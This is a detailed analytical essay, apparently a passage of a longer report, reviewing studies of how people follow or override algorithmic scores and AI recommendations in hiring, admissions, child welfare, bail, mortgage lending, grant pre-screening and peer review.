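Without AI, recruiters made the right decision 72% of the time. They were right about 74% of the time with the 85% accurate AI and 75% of the time with the 75% accurate AI, but the difference between the two AIs could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point measure that accounted for recruiters' confidence, the advantage of the less accurate AI was borderline significant. Dell'Acqua attributes this advantage mainly to experienced recruiters, but the estimates for less experienced recruiters are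 too imprecise to show that the two groups differed.

These figures also suggest that recruiters with the better AI relied on it too little. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74%. They agreed with the AI in about 74% of cases, which implies that they overrode roughly half of its wrong recommendations and a fifth of its right ones.

The 53% agreement rate that Dell'Acqua reports for the 75% AI is harder to believe. Given the recruiters' accuracy, it would mean that they caught about 95% of the AI's mistakes, yet recruiters working alone were wrong about more than a quarter of the applicants. The 53% figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

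### Biased recommendations for equally qualified candidates

The experiment behind the 90% figure used biased recommendations. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited people in the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The 528 participants with usable data chose candidates for 16 occupations, eight with high status and pay, such as nurse practitioner, and eight with low status and pay, such as housekeeper.

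In each of four scenarios, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Names and membership of student and cultural groups identified two candidates as white men and two as Asian, Black or Hispanic men. These four were equally qualified. ChatGPT had written their work histories, and the researchers used those that a separate group of raters had judged most similar in quality. The fifth candidate was unqualified and served partly as an attention check. The researchers excluded the 15% of scenarios in which participants chose him.

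The first scenario had no AI. In the other three, participants saw simulated recommendations from a neutral AI, a moderately biased one and a severely biased one, in random order. The neutral AI recommended one white candidate and one non-white candidate. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The moderately biased AI favoured either white or non-white candidates, at the rates at which three real language models had favoured white candidates.

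Participants who passed over the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often they chose more white than non-white candidates, estimated from 1,526 scenarios, and how often the AI favoured white candidates.

| AI recommendations | AI, high-status jobs | Participants, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | Participants, low-status jobs |
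|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Participants' choices with no AI and with neutral AI did not differ significantly. When the AI was moderately biased, participants favoured white candidates at nearly the same rate as it did, and when it was severely biased, they resisted only a little. Wilson and colleagues compared each kind of biased recommendation with both no AI and neutral AI, and 13 of the 16 comparisons were statistically significant.

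The 90% figure comes from tests in which the AI's recommendations were severely biased and the jobs were high-status. It is the chance that a participant chose both candidates from the favoured group and only one from the other, which would happen about half the time if participants ignored the AI. Norton (2026) calls the participants recruiters in the headline, *Recruiters Follow AI’s Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, but they were members of the public, many with only a little hiring experience.

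The figures imply that a candidate had a 95% chance of an interview if the severely biased AI recommended them and a 55% chance if it didn't. The chances would have been 100% and 50% if the AI's two choices had automatically got interviews and a coin toss had decided which of the other two got the last place. Participants therefore passed on about 80% of the AI's effect in high-status jobs, and about 70% in low-status ones. This measure differs slightly from the pass-through defined earlier, because the recommendations for all four candidates changed at once.

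Participants had little reason to suspect the AI. Each saw only one severely biased scenario, and even an unbiased AI that picked two of the four candidates at random would choose two from the same group a third of the time. The CVs did not contradict the recommendations either, so it is unclear whether the result counts as automation bias in the strict sense.

Participants who distrusted the AI's recommendations were still influenced by them. Those who later rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when a severely biased AI recommended the other candidates. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only about 4% when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49% when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice bias more easily when it is familiar, though this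 part of their analysis was exploratory.

Some participants, chosen at random, took an implicit association test before looking at the CVs, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures to detect unconscious associations, here between race and status. Taking it first shifted choices by about 13% away from stereotypes, for example towards Black candidates for high-status jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but no individual comparison was.

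The University of Washington says that bias dropped by 13% in the study, but this doesn't show that participants followed the AI less. The estimate averages over every kind of recommendation, as well as cases with no recommendation. When the AI favoured Black candidates for a high-status job, a shift towards those candidates would have meant following the AI more.

### Professionals who often disagreed with the AI

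Working professionals followed the AI much less closely in an experiment from the summer of 2023. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make 12 choices, each between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

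Some professionals chose between applicants without AI. Others saw grades from an AI that used gender and nationality or from one that left them out, and they knew which. Those who saw grades chose the applicant with the higher grade only about 55% of the time, even when it was two steps higher. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but the professionals got no feedback on results, so they had not seen the AI err. They seem to have been reluctant to rely on it from the start.

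The AI's bias still affected the professionals' choices. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women over otherwise similar men, but with the AI that used gender and strongly favoured men, they favoured men too. A reviewer can disagree with an AI nearly half the time and still pass on its bias, because small shifts in the same direction add up over many decisions.

### Why the admissions officers responded differently

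The experiment by Wilson and colleagues and the one in admissions differed in at least these respects:

| Feature | Hiring experiment | Admissions experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers | Paid online participants | Experienced admissions officers |
| AI output | Recommendations of particular candidates | A score from 1 to 10, as a rough guide |
| Candidates | Four equally qualified people | Thousands of people with very different files |
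| Source of the differences | A bias towards one racial group | Arbitrary disagreement between two models |
| Size of the differences | Recommended or not recommended | Mostly one or two deciles |
| Conditions | Four minutes, imaginary jobs | A busy season, real places |

The low admission rate explains little of the gap, although a score changes fewer outcomes where few people get in. In the bell-curve model used earlier, reversing the severe bias in high-status jobs had the same effect as shifting participants' own opinions by 2.6 standard deviations. A shift of that size would raise a 4% chance of admission to about 81%. In the admissions experiment, the higher score raised that chance to an estimated 4.4%, a shift of less than 0.05 standard deviations.

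Equal qualifications probably explain much more. A participant with no strong preference among four similar CVs could follow the recommendation without trusting it much, and the people chosen would be just as qualified. An admissions officer who had just read a weak application had a reason to reject it whatever the score. A standard deviation of opinion also represents a much smaller difference in quality when candidates are nearly alike, so comparing 2.6 with 0.05 exaggerates how much more the participants trusted the AI. Wilson and colleagues' AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the study did not test whether participants would follow it to a clearly worse choice.

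The form of the output is another plausible explanation. Participants had to name three people, and the severely biased AI had already named two. In admissions, an officer who saw a 7 instead of a 6 learned little about whether to admit the applicant, because the university rejected nearly everyone with either score. Presentation also seems to matter in lending, where results differed between advisory scores and decisions that took effect unless officers changed them. But the small size of most differences between the two admissions scores is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues' data show no steady response even where the scores were four to six deciles apart.

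Evidence is mixed on whether professional experience makes people less likely to follow an automated recommendation. In Wilson and colleagues' exploratory analysis, hiring experience did not help predict participants' choices, though a single survey question is a crude measure of it. The professional recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study agreed about three-quarters of the time with an AI that was 85% accurate, while the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment often went against the higher grade. Professional norms may matter more than years of practice. Admissions norms encourage officers to use their own judgement, whereas EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that the human resources and banking professionals needed clearer guidelines on when to override the AI.

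The consistency of the bias is a weaker explanation for why participants followed the AI. They saw too few scenarios to learn the pattern, and because the candidates were equally qualified, choosing whom to recommend was as arbitrary as choosing between two admissions models. Consistency matters more for the consequences, because the losses fall mainly on one group when reviewers follow a consistent bias, whereas following arbitrary differences helps some applicants and hurts others.

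No published study appears to have varied these features together. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) simulated hiring with biased recommendations and varied whether an explanation came with them. This design could show how explanations affect people's response to bias, but not whether professionals would respond differently to a label than to a score.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya, 2026) compared manual searches by recruiters, AI matching and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation was associated with fairer results. This fits the idea that time helps people resist a biased tool, but the analysis did not randomise time pressure, and Kaya works for Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company.

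*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, published in September 2026, still calls for experiments that randomise the interface and include a group that sees no AI output. One such experiment could give recruiters and admissions officers the same files, including close calls and easy cases, and show some of them a recommendation and others a decile. Also varying the time limit would test whether the four-minute deadline made people follow the AI, but it would require many more participants.

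## When overrides help some groups more than others

Discretion can reduce the average harm from a score and still widen the gap between groups. Suppose a score wrongly rejects 100 urban applicants and 100 rural ones. Admissions readers overturn 40 of the urban rejections but only 10 of the rural ones, perhaps because they know the city schools better. Wrongful rejections fall from 200 to 150, but the gap between the groups grows from 0 to 30, because 60 urban and 90 rural applicants are still wrongly rejected.

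No rural applicant is worse off here than under the score alone, so someone who cares mainly about the total would keep the readers. This argument is weaker when places are limited, because if the 50 rescued applicants displace 25 people from each group, rural applicants gain 10 places but lose 25.

### Child-welfare workers who kept a gap from growing

The best-known evidence that discretion can narrow a gap comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) compared the workers' decisions from 2016 to 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a high risk score. The racial gap in investigation rates would have been 20 percentage points under that policy, but it was 9 points when workers who saw the scores made the decisions.

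The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors, such as faulty identifiers for individual children. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with corrected data, which reduced the number of children from 51,750 to 35,697. The table shows the share of children investigated among calls where workers could choose whether to investigate.

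| Analysis | Who decided | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Score alone (hypothetical) | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Original | Workers with the score | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Original | Workers before the score existed | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Corrected | Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Corrected | Workers with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
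| Corrected | Workers before the score existed | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The main finding still held after the correction, but the last row shows that the gap families faced hardly changed. The workers' gap was 7.8 points before the county introduced the score and 7.1 points afterwards, so workers seem to have kept the score from widening the gap without narrowing it much. De-Arteaga and colleagues found much the same in their before-and-after comparison, where investigations fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Other things may have changed in the county over the same period, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the score.

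A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer. If the score overstated the danger to Black children, the workers were right to dismiss more of those calls, but if it didn't, they may have left some children at risk. Stapleton and colleagues checked decisions against the outcomes the score was built to predict. Accuracy differed between Black and white children by 13.6 points for the score alone and by 5.8 points for the workers, which is somewhat reassuring. However, an investigation can lead to a child's removal from home, so these outcomes partly depend on the decisions they are used to judge. Overall, the score was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers in the original analysis but 2 points less accurate in the corrected one.

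In a newer field experiment, having a score available may have reduced the racial gap. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (2025) compares workers' decisions with and without an algorithmic tool. When the tool was available, workers investigated Black children with below-median risk scores much less often, at rates close to those for other children. The estimates are imprecise, but all point in the same direction. Perhaps a low score gave workers a reason to dismiss calls they would otherwise have investigated to be safe.

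### Bail judges who made a gap wider

Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, studied a Kentucky bail reform that set a default recommendation based on the defendant's risk score and let judges override it. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, judges replaced the default with harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, which widened racial disparities in pretrial detention.

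Judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants, who therefore benefited less from it. In Allegheny County, by contrast, overrides narrowed the racial gap, because workers often declined to investigate when the score was high, and did so more often for Black children.

Albright compared similar defendants, whereas the Allegheny figures compare all Black children with all white children, so the two studies don't show whether social workers use discretion more fairly than judges. Workers could narrow the gap in the Allegheny totals and still treat a Black child and a white child with the same score and similar records differently.

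### Professionals with a fair AI and a biased one

Children's services and courts differ from hiring and lending, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied directly in the experiment where 1,411 human resources and banking professionals often went against the AI's grades. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment in full.

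The researchers trained both AIs on how 528 people had performed on sums and in the loan-repayment game. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and it favoured men and Germans. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

The two applicants in each choice usually differed in either gender or nationality, and their overall grades were never more than two steps apart. This let Gaudeul and colleagues estimate how much each characteristic affected the choice while accounting for the others.

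Without AI, the professionals preferred women. With the generic AI they preferred men, and with the fair AI they showed no gender preference. They favoured Germans with either AI and without one. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair AI that relying on it would not. These messages made no detectable difference to how often the professionals followed the AI.

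The professionals also tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, with Germans favoring Germans and Italians favoring Italians. These preferences influenced choices about equally whether the professionals had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. This is evidence against some researchers' worry that a neutral grade would help biased reviewers discriminate more precisely by giving them a baseline to adjust. But it also suggests that a fair AI does little to restrain the biases of the person using it.

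An employer could not have found the gender bias by asking its staff. Before making any choices, 51% of the professionals said they preferred male applicants, but those without AI then favoured women.

The results also weaken the argument that a model should be allowed to use gender and nationality because they make it more accurate. The table shows the professionals' average result and what they would have achieved by always following the AI. Results are measured in points repaid on a loan of 100 for lending, and in correct sums for hiring.

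| Task and AI | Actual choices | Always following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lending, generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Lending, no AI | 109.1 | – |
| Hiring, generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Hiring, no AI | 59.1 | – |

In hiring, leaving out gender and nationality would have lowered results by 3.6 sums per hire if professionals had always followed the AI. In practice it did not lower results, because they overrode the generic AI, which used both, too often to benefit from its extra accuracy. In lending, the loss was 2.6 points, compared with 4.9 if they had always followed the AI. The figures for always following the AI may be too favorable, since the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants.

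EU Policy Lab concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for reviewers who have no extra information. The professionals saw a short table of the applicants' characteristics, with no letters or conversations, so they had little chance to correct the AI's omissions. Reviewers with full files might do better, or they might have more material to justify a preference.

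### Mortgage lenders who were stricter than the software

Mortgage lending provides evidence from real decisions. Most American mortgages go through a government-related programme, such as Fannie Mae's or the Federal Housing Administration's, whose automated system recommends whether to approve the loan. These systems cannot use race, ethnicity or stand-ins such as the applicant's neighbourhood. The lender makes the final decision and often applies its own stricter standards, known as overlays.

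Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential data on mortgage applications to see whether lenders' decisions added to the racial gap in denials. In 2018 and 2019, lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Recorded differences in risk explain most of this gap. For example, Black applicants' average credit score was over 40 points lower than white applicants'.

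In their 2024 working paper, Bhutta and colleagues accounted for the automated recommendation, credit score, debt payments relative to income, loan size relative to the home's value, and other risk factors. Black applicants were still 2 percentage points more likely to be turned down than similar white applicants, and Hispanic and Asian applicants were about 1 point more likely. Munnell and colleagues (1996) had found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants in lending in the early 1990s.

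Bhutta and colleagues think that even the remaining gap overstates discrimination. The automated recommendations also differed by race among applicants who looked alike in the researchers' data. The systems do not use race, so the differences must have come from risk factors missing from that data, such as savings. Lenders may have considered the same factors.

To test this, they measured each lender's strictness by how often it denied white applicants with given recorded characteristics. The least strict lenders had almost no unexplained gap, and stricter lenders had larger ones. Stricter lenders' loans also performed better than expected from the recorded facts, as they would if those lenders were screening out real risks.

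That is good evidence, but biased discretion could also produce larger gaps at strict lenders, because a lender that often departs from the recommendation has more opportunities to treat applicants unequally. Better loan performance makes bias less likely to be the whole explanation, though both explanations could be true. Bhutta and colleagues also looked for larger gaps where they expected more discrimination, such as places with less competition between lenders or more racial hostility, and found no clear sign of them.

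Overlays can widen a gap between groups even if lenders treat everyone with the same file identically. Suppose the software recommends approval for 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and a lender then rejects anyone below its own minimum credit score. If that rules out 50 applicants in one group and 150 in the other, it creates a 10-percentage-point gap in approval rates. A researcher who compares applicants with the same recommendation will find that gap, which is the effect of the lender's overrides. Comparing only applicants who also have the same credit score will show no gap, because the lender treated similar applicants alike. Bhutta and colleagues accept that such standards may not be entirely justified when the government bears most of the credit risk.

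Denial rates can also miss unequal treatment earlier in the process. Lenders often attributed the unexplained denials to incomplete applications or information they could not verify, which could mean that loan officers gave minority applicants less help with the paperwork. Bhutta and colleagues found that minority borrowers received poorer service. For instance, lenders were less likely to complete their loans on time.

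### Counting overrides by group and direction

To find out whom its readers' discretion helps, an institution has to count favourable and unfavourable overrides separately. Suppose the software recommends accepting 100 urban applicants and rejecting another 100, and does the same for rural applicants. Readers accept 20 of the urban applicants marked for rejection and reject 5 of those marked for acceptance. They accept 5 of the rural applicants marked for rejection and reject 20 of those marked for acceptance. The override rate is 12.5% for both groups, but urban applicants get 15 more places than the software recommended and rural applicants get 15 fewer.

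The comparison also has to be among people with similar scores. At the university Lee and colleagues studied, applicants from underrepresented minorities had an average decile of 7.4 from one model and 7.9 from the other, compared with about 5 for everyone else. The university rejected most applicants at every score level. If it counted every rejected applicant with an 8 or more as an override, it would find more overrides among minority applicants even if officers treated applicants with the same score alike.

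Comparing overrides for applicants with similar scores is not enough to show bias, because the rest of the file may contain a good reason to depart from the score. Experimenters can solve this by making the candidates equally qualified, as Wilson and colleagues did in their hiring study. An institution working from its own records can compare applicants with similar grades, courses and circumstances, but, like the mortgage researchers, it cannot account for unrecorded information that influenced readers. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend letting users justify their overrides, which would help record this information, and monitoring the resulting decisions for bias.

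Differences between groups can also come from how files are assigned to readers. If stricter readers handle most of the rural applications, rural applicants will get fewer favourable overrides even though each reader treats rural and other applicants alike. The remedy would then be to assign files differently or agree on a common standard, rather than to train individual readers to avoid bias.

Equal override rates are the right target only if the score is equally accurate for both groups. If a score underrates rural applicants, readers have to raise their scores more often to correct the error. Determining whether it underrates them requires evidence about which overrides were correct, and that evidence is scarce for contested decisions such as admissions.

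Even with good records, a single year may contain too few cases to detect a difference between groups. In the admissions experiment, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 1.6 percentage points for underrepresented minorities and 0.25 points for other applicants. The difference of 1.3 points has a standard error of about 1.3, so it could easily be due to chance. An experiment of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference were at least about 3.6 points, which is about two-thirds of the university's overall admission rate.

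## Scores that act before anyone reads the file

The loan officers, recruiters and admissions officers in the earlier studies could depart from a score because they had the case in front of them. A pre-screen can prevent this by rejecting applicants before anyone reads their files. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are strong, and a pre-screen passes 200 people, 70 of them strong. Even readers who never make a mistake can accept only those 70 strong applicants. The other 30 are among the 800 whose files nobody opens, so readers cannot overrule the score for them.

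The pre-screen may still be the best option if the office has time to read only 200 files, because choosing them at random would give it about 20 strong applicants instead of 70. But if its readers could read all 1,000 files and recognise 80% of the strong applicants, they would find 80, which is more than the 70 that perfect readers could find after the pre-screen.

An institution will miss this loss if it measures buffering only among the files that people read. Readers who ignore the score have an algorithmic sensitivity of zero for those 200 files. But for a strong applicant just below the line, a slightly higher score would turn certain rejection into certain acceptance. Pass-through for that applicant is 100% relative to an automatic rule with the same line, even though the readers ignore the score. To estimate how many strong applicants it is losing, the institution has to read some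 of the files its pre-screen rejected. In this example, a random sample of 100 of those files would contain about four strong applicants.

### Reading order

Ranking can have a weaker form of the same effect when time is short. Suppose the office's readers open all 1,000 files in order of score but have to skim the last 800. They recognise 95% of the strong applicants in the first 200 files, but only 70% of those in the last 800. They therefore miss three or four of the 70 strong applicants in the first 200 and nine of the 30 in the last 800. A strong applicant ranked in the last 800 is six times as likely to be overlooked as one ranked in the first 200.

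There is little evidence on how large this effect is in practice. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Fabris and colleagues of hiring with fewer applications, in which people short-listed applicants from the bottom half of a ranking 18% to 31% of the time. A low rank did not rule those applicants out, but the figures alone don't show how they would have done with a higher rank. In the admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues, officers could open high-scoring files first, so the small estimated effect of a higher score includes any advantage from being read early.

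### Repeated rejection by one vendor's software

Bommasani and colleagues, a team led from Stanford, studied a pre-screen that employers were using. They obtained records from pymetrics, whose software assessed job applicants for 156 employers. The data cover about 3.4 million people and 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current staff in the role from random people in the pymetrics database, based on how they played. The model then gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of applications.

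Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because the average position received 2,404 applications, and an employer could hardly review them all by hand. The assumption is reasonable, but they did not observe what employers did with the recommendations. Some employers also saw three or five tiers instead of two labels.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. The researchers found that, for every number of applications, people were rejected from all the positions they applied to more often than they would have been if each position had kept its rejection rate but the results had been unrelated. As a rough guide, if every position rejected 41.8% of applicants and the results were unrelated, about 3% of people with four applications would get no recommendation, and about one in 6,000 of those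 with ten.

Only 522 applicants submitted exactly ten applications, so the 4% figure for that group represents about 20 people. The figure for four applications is much more reliable because it represents about 3,600 people. About 84% of applicants applied to only one position, so the data cannot show whether the same software would have rejected them repeatedly.

Researchers had predicted this kind of clustering. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled what happens when many firms rank candidates with the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) then proposed that systems with shared components would tend to fail the same people. Pymetrics also stored applicants' game results and reused them for any other position it screened for in the next 330 days, so one bad session could hurt an applicant's chances with several employers.

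To show that the clustering is unusual, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. There, rejection by every company was about as common as chance would predict. But the earlier researchers designed the CVs to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in quality, so even employers with separate, competent screening methods would tend to reject the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure applicants' quality, so their data show that rejections cluster but not how much of this comes from sharing a vendor. A better test would follow real people who apply to employers with different vendors.

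The researchers also had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But nobody applies for every job. When the researchers limited each person to positions connected to their real applications through shared applicants, a person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the results were unrelated. A recommendation only gets an applicant into the pool that a recruiter might consider.

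*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If firms hire in turn from the same ranking, the best candidates leave the pool as they find jobs, and the next firm can hire someone the first rejected. The number of people without jobs then depends on the number of jobs, and the shared algorithm affects only who they are. This seems right about the total, but it is less reassuring for an applicant facing a fixed pass mark. A score below 0.5 stays below 0.5 after better candidates have found work, and a typical pymetrics position would still have had about 1,400 recommended applications.

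The excluded people may also come disproportionately from one group. American regulators look for adverse impact with the four-fifths rule, which flags a position when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most-selected group's and the gap is statistically significant. When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the positions, no racial group fell below that line. When they examined positions separately, 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. Those positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications and 14.7% of Asian applicants'. (Stanford HAI describes these as shares of applicants, but the paper's figures for applicants are higher, at 30.7% and 18.5%.) Recruiters who opened only the recommended files could have passed these gaps on even if they treated everyone in those files alike.

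### Recruiters and the material they judge

AI can also shape a decision before a person reads the file by preparing what the person reads. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), which calls AI an "invisible architect" of hiring, is based on interviews with 22 American recruiting professionals between September and December 2025. The recruiters overwhelmingly believed that they controlled hiring decisions and that AI only helped with low-level tasks, but they described using generative AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and to summarise CVs and interviews.

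Some of these low-level tasks were pre-screening. One recruiter described her office's AI tool as a filter that saved her time, and saw no need to double-check the candidates it filtered out. Another said she could "almost blindly" move forward the 15% of candidates an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the outcome and the bot did only what she told it.

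A bad rubric is harder to notice than a bad recommendation. A director of recruitment who said his team made no real hiring decisions with AI also described staff using an AI-written rubric without reviewing it. The seventh item did not belong in the rubric and led to inappropriate rankings of candidates. The interviewers had no recommendation to override because the mistake was in the rubric itself.

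Summaries can cause a similar problem. One recruiter put AI summaries of interviews into candidates' files for the hiring manager, and said people very rarely went back to the transcript. If a summary leaves out a candidate's best answer, a manager who relies on the summary cannot give the candidate credit for that answer.

These interviews show that recruiters can feel in control while leaving AI output unchecked, but they don't show how much the AI changed whom recruiters hired. People also write poor rubrics and incomplete notes, and Surati and colleagues did not compare these with the AI's. The sample is small and selective. The researchers contacted 560 people to find 19 of their participants, and looked only for recruiters who used generative AI. An experiment could measure the AI's influence directly by randomly assigning managers different summaries of the same candidate.

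### Virginia Tech's second reader

Several recruiters said that applicants using AI had flooded them with irrelevant applications, which gave them a reason to filter automatically. Virginia Tech also turned to AI after receiving a record 57,622 applications for autumn 2025, but it kept a human reader for every essay.

Each applicant to Virginia Tech submits four short essays. Two people used to score each essay, and a third stepped in if their scores differed by more than four points on a 12-point scale. According to the university's *FAQs* (2025), one person and one AI model now score each essay, and a second person steps in if the scores differ by more than two points. Gecker reports that a human reader averages two minutes per essay. At that rate, replacing one reader for some 230,000 essays would save about 7,700 hours, close to the university's estimate of at least 8,000.

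The model can do little harm to an applicant by itself, because the university uses it only to confirm the human score. If the reader correctly gives an essay a 9 and the model gives it a 5, another person reads the essay. The same check can catch a tired reader who gives a 5 to an essay that deserves a 9. A four-point gap would not have triggered another reading under the old rule.

The check fails when the reader and the model make the same mistake. If an essay deserves a 10 but the reader gives it a 6 and the model a 7, nobody looks again, even with the lower threshold, because the scores are only a point apart. Admissions staff still make the final decision, but the close scores give them no reason to reread the essay.

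How often this happens depends on how closely the model's mistakes match the readers'. Suppose a reader and the model each badly misjudge one essay in ten, and are equally likely to score it too high or too low. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will err in the same direction on one essay in 200. If the model repeats half of the reader's mistakes, both will do so on at least one essay in 20. Virginia Tech trained the model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric, so it may have picked up some of the readers' habits. Two human readers can also make the same mistakes, so the rate for a reader and the model should be compared with the rate for two readers. Virginia Tech (2025) announced that its researchers had tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but gave no results.

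The agreement is also worth much less if readers see the model's score before choosing their own, since they may anchor on it. Neither the announcement nor the FAQs specify which comes first.

### Grant proposals flagged for rejection

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity, has people check an AI pre-screen of biomedical grant proposals. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. They work for the foundation and its suppliers, but they report the system's mistakes in some detail.

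The foundation trained three language models on the text of earlier proposals and the scores that peer reviewers gave them. A proposal is flagged only if all three models place it in the weakest of three classes. Two people then check each flagged proposal, and either can send it to full peer review by expressing a reasonable doubt. Unflagged proposals go to peer review as usual.

In 2022 the foundation ran the system alongside its normal process, without letting it affect any applicant. It began using the system for real decisions in 2023. The 2025 figures below come from *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

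| Year | Proposals | Flagged by the models | Rescued by people | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

People rescued between 26% and 38% of the flagged proposals, so they were not simply approving the models' choices. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say these cases highlight the importance of the human check, but it is unclear how much the rescues achieved. None of the 30 proposals rescued in the trial had reached the interview stage in the normal process. One of the 35 rescued in 2023 did, but it did not win funding.

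In the trial, all three models also flagged a proposal that both reviewers agreed to discard, but the normal process funded it. Judged by the foundation's final decision, the models and the reviewers were all wrong. The foundation funded roughly 30 projects that year, a success rate of around 5%, and the new system would have discarded one of them.

The project was very unlike the usual winners. The models were trained on past proposals, and the reviewers had sat on past selection committees, so both may have wrongly rated an unusual proposal as weak. The reviewers told the foundation that knowing an algorithm had flagged a proposal could influence them, a known cause of automation bias. The foundation replied that hiding the flag would force them to do a full review. It wants them to rescue proposals when in doubt, because losing a project is much worse than doing an unnecessary peer review.

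The flag may not be the whole explanation. The foundation had mixed in 13 proposals that none of the models had flagged, and the reviewers wanted to discard one that later won funding. The live system would have sent that proposal straight to peer review. Weak proposals that the models fail to flag also go there and take up some of peer reviewers' time, but the reviewers can still reject them on their merits.

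Checking every flag is practical here because the models flag only about a fifth of proposals. In 2025, two quick checks on each of 122 proposals spared peer reviewers 76 full assessments. In the example of 1,000 applicants, the same safeguard would require 1,600 checks.

The foundation could identify the shared mistake in 2022 only because every proposal also went through the normal process. Now that removed proposals get no peer review, it cannot tell whether any of them would have won. It also plans to retrain the models each year and treat the discarded proposals as examples of weak ones, so the next models could learn to repeat a shared mistake. Sending a random sample of the proposals marked for removal to full peer review would help the foundation find such mistakes. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues wrote in 2024 that applicants could not contest a removal, and urged the foundation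 to create an appeal process.

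## Peer review with AI-written reviews and scores

The "la Caixa" Foundation chose its models and told its reviewers how it used them. In academic publishing, reviewers often introduce AI themselves, without any such decision by the journal or conference, by using chatbots to help write their reviews. Much of the evidence on this practice comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that publishes the reviews and scores of both accepted and rejected papers.

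### From reviews to a decision

At ICLR, three or more reviewers usually read each paper, write comments and score it from 1 to 10. The authors reply, and the reviewers can then change their scores. An area chair, who handles a batch of papers, weighs the scores, the arguments and the reply, and writes a report recommending acceptance or rejection. More senior chairs compare these recommendations and make the final decisions. At a journal, an editor weighs the reviews and the reply.

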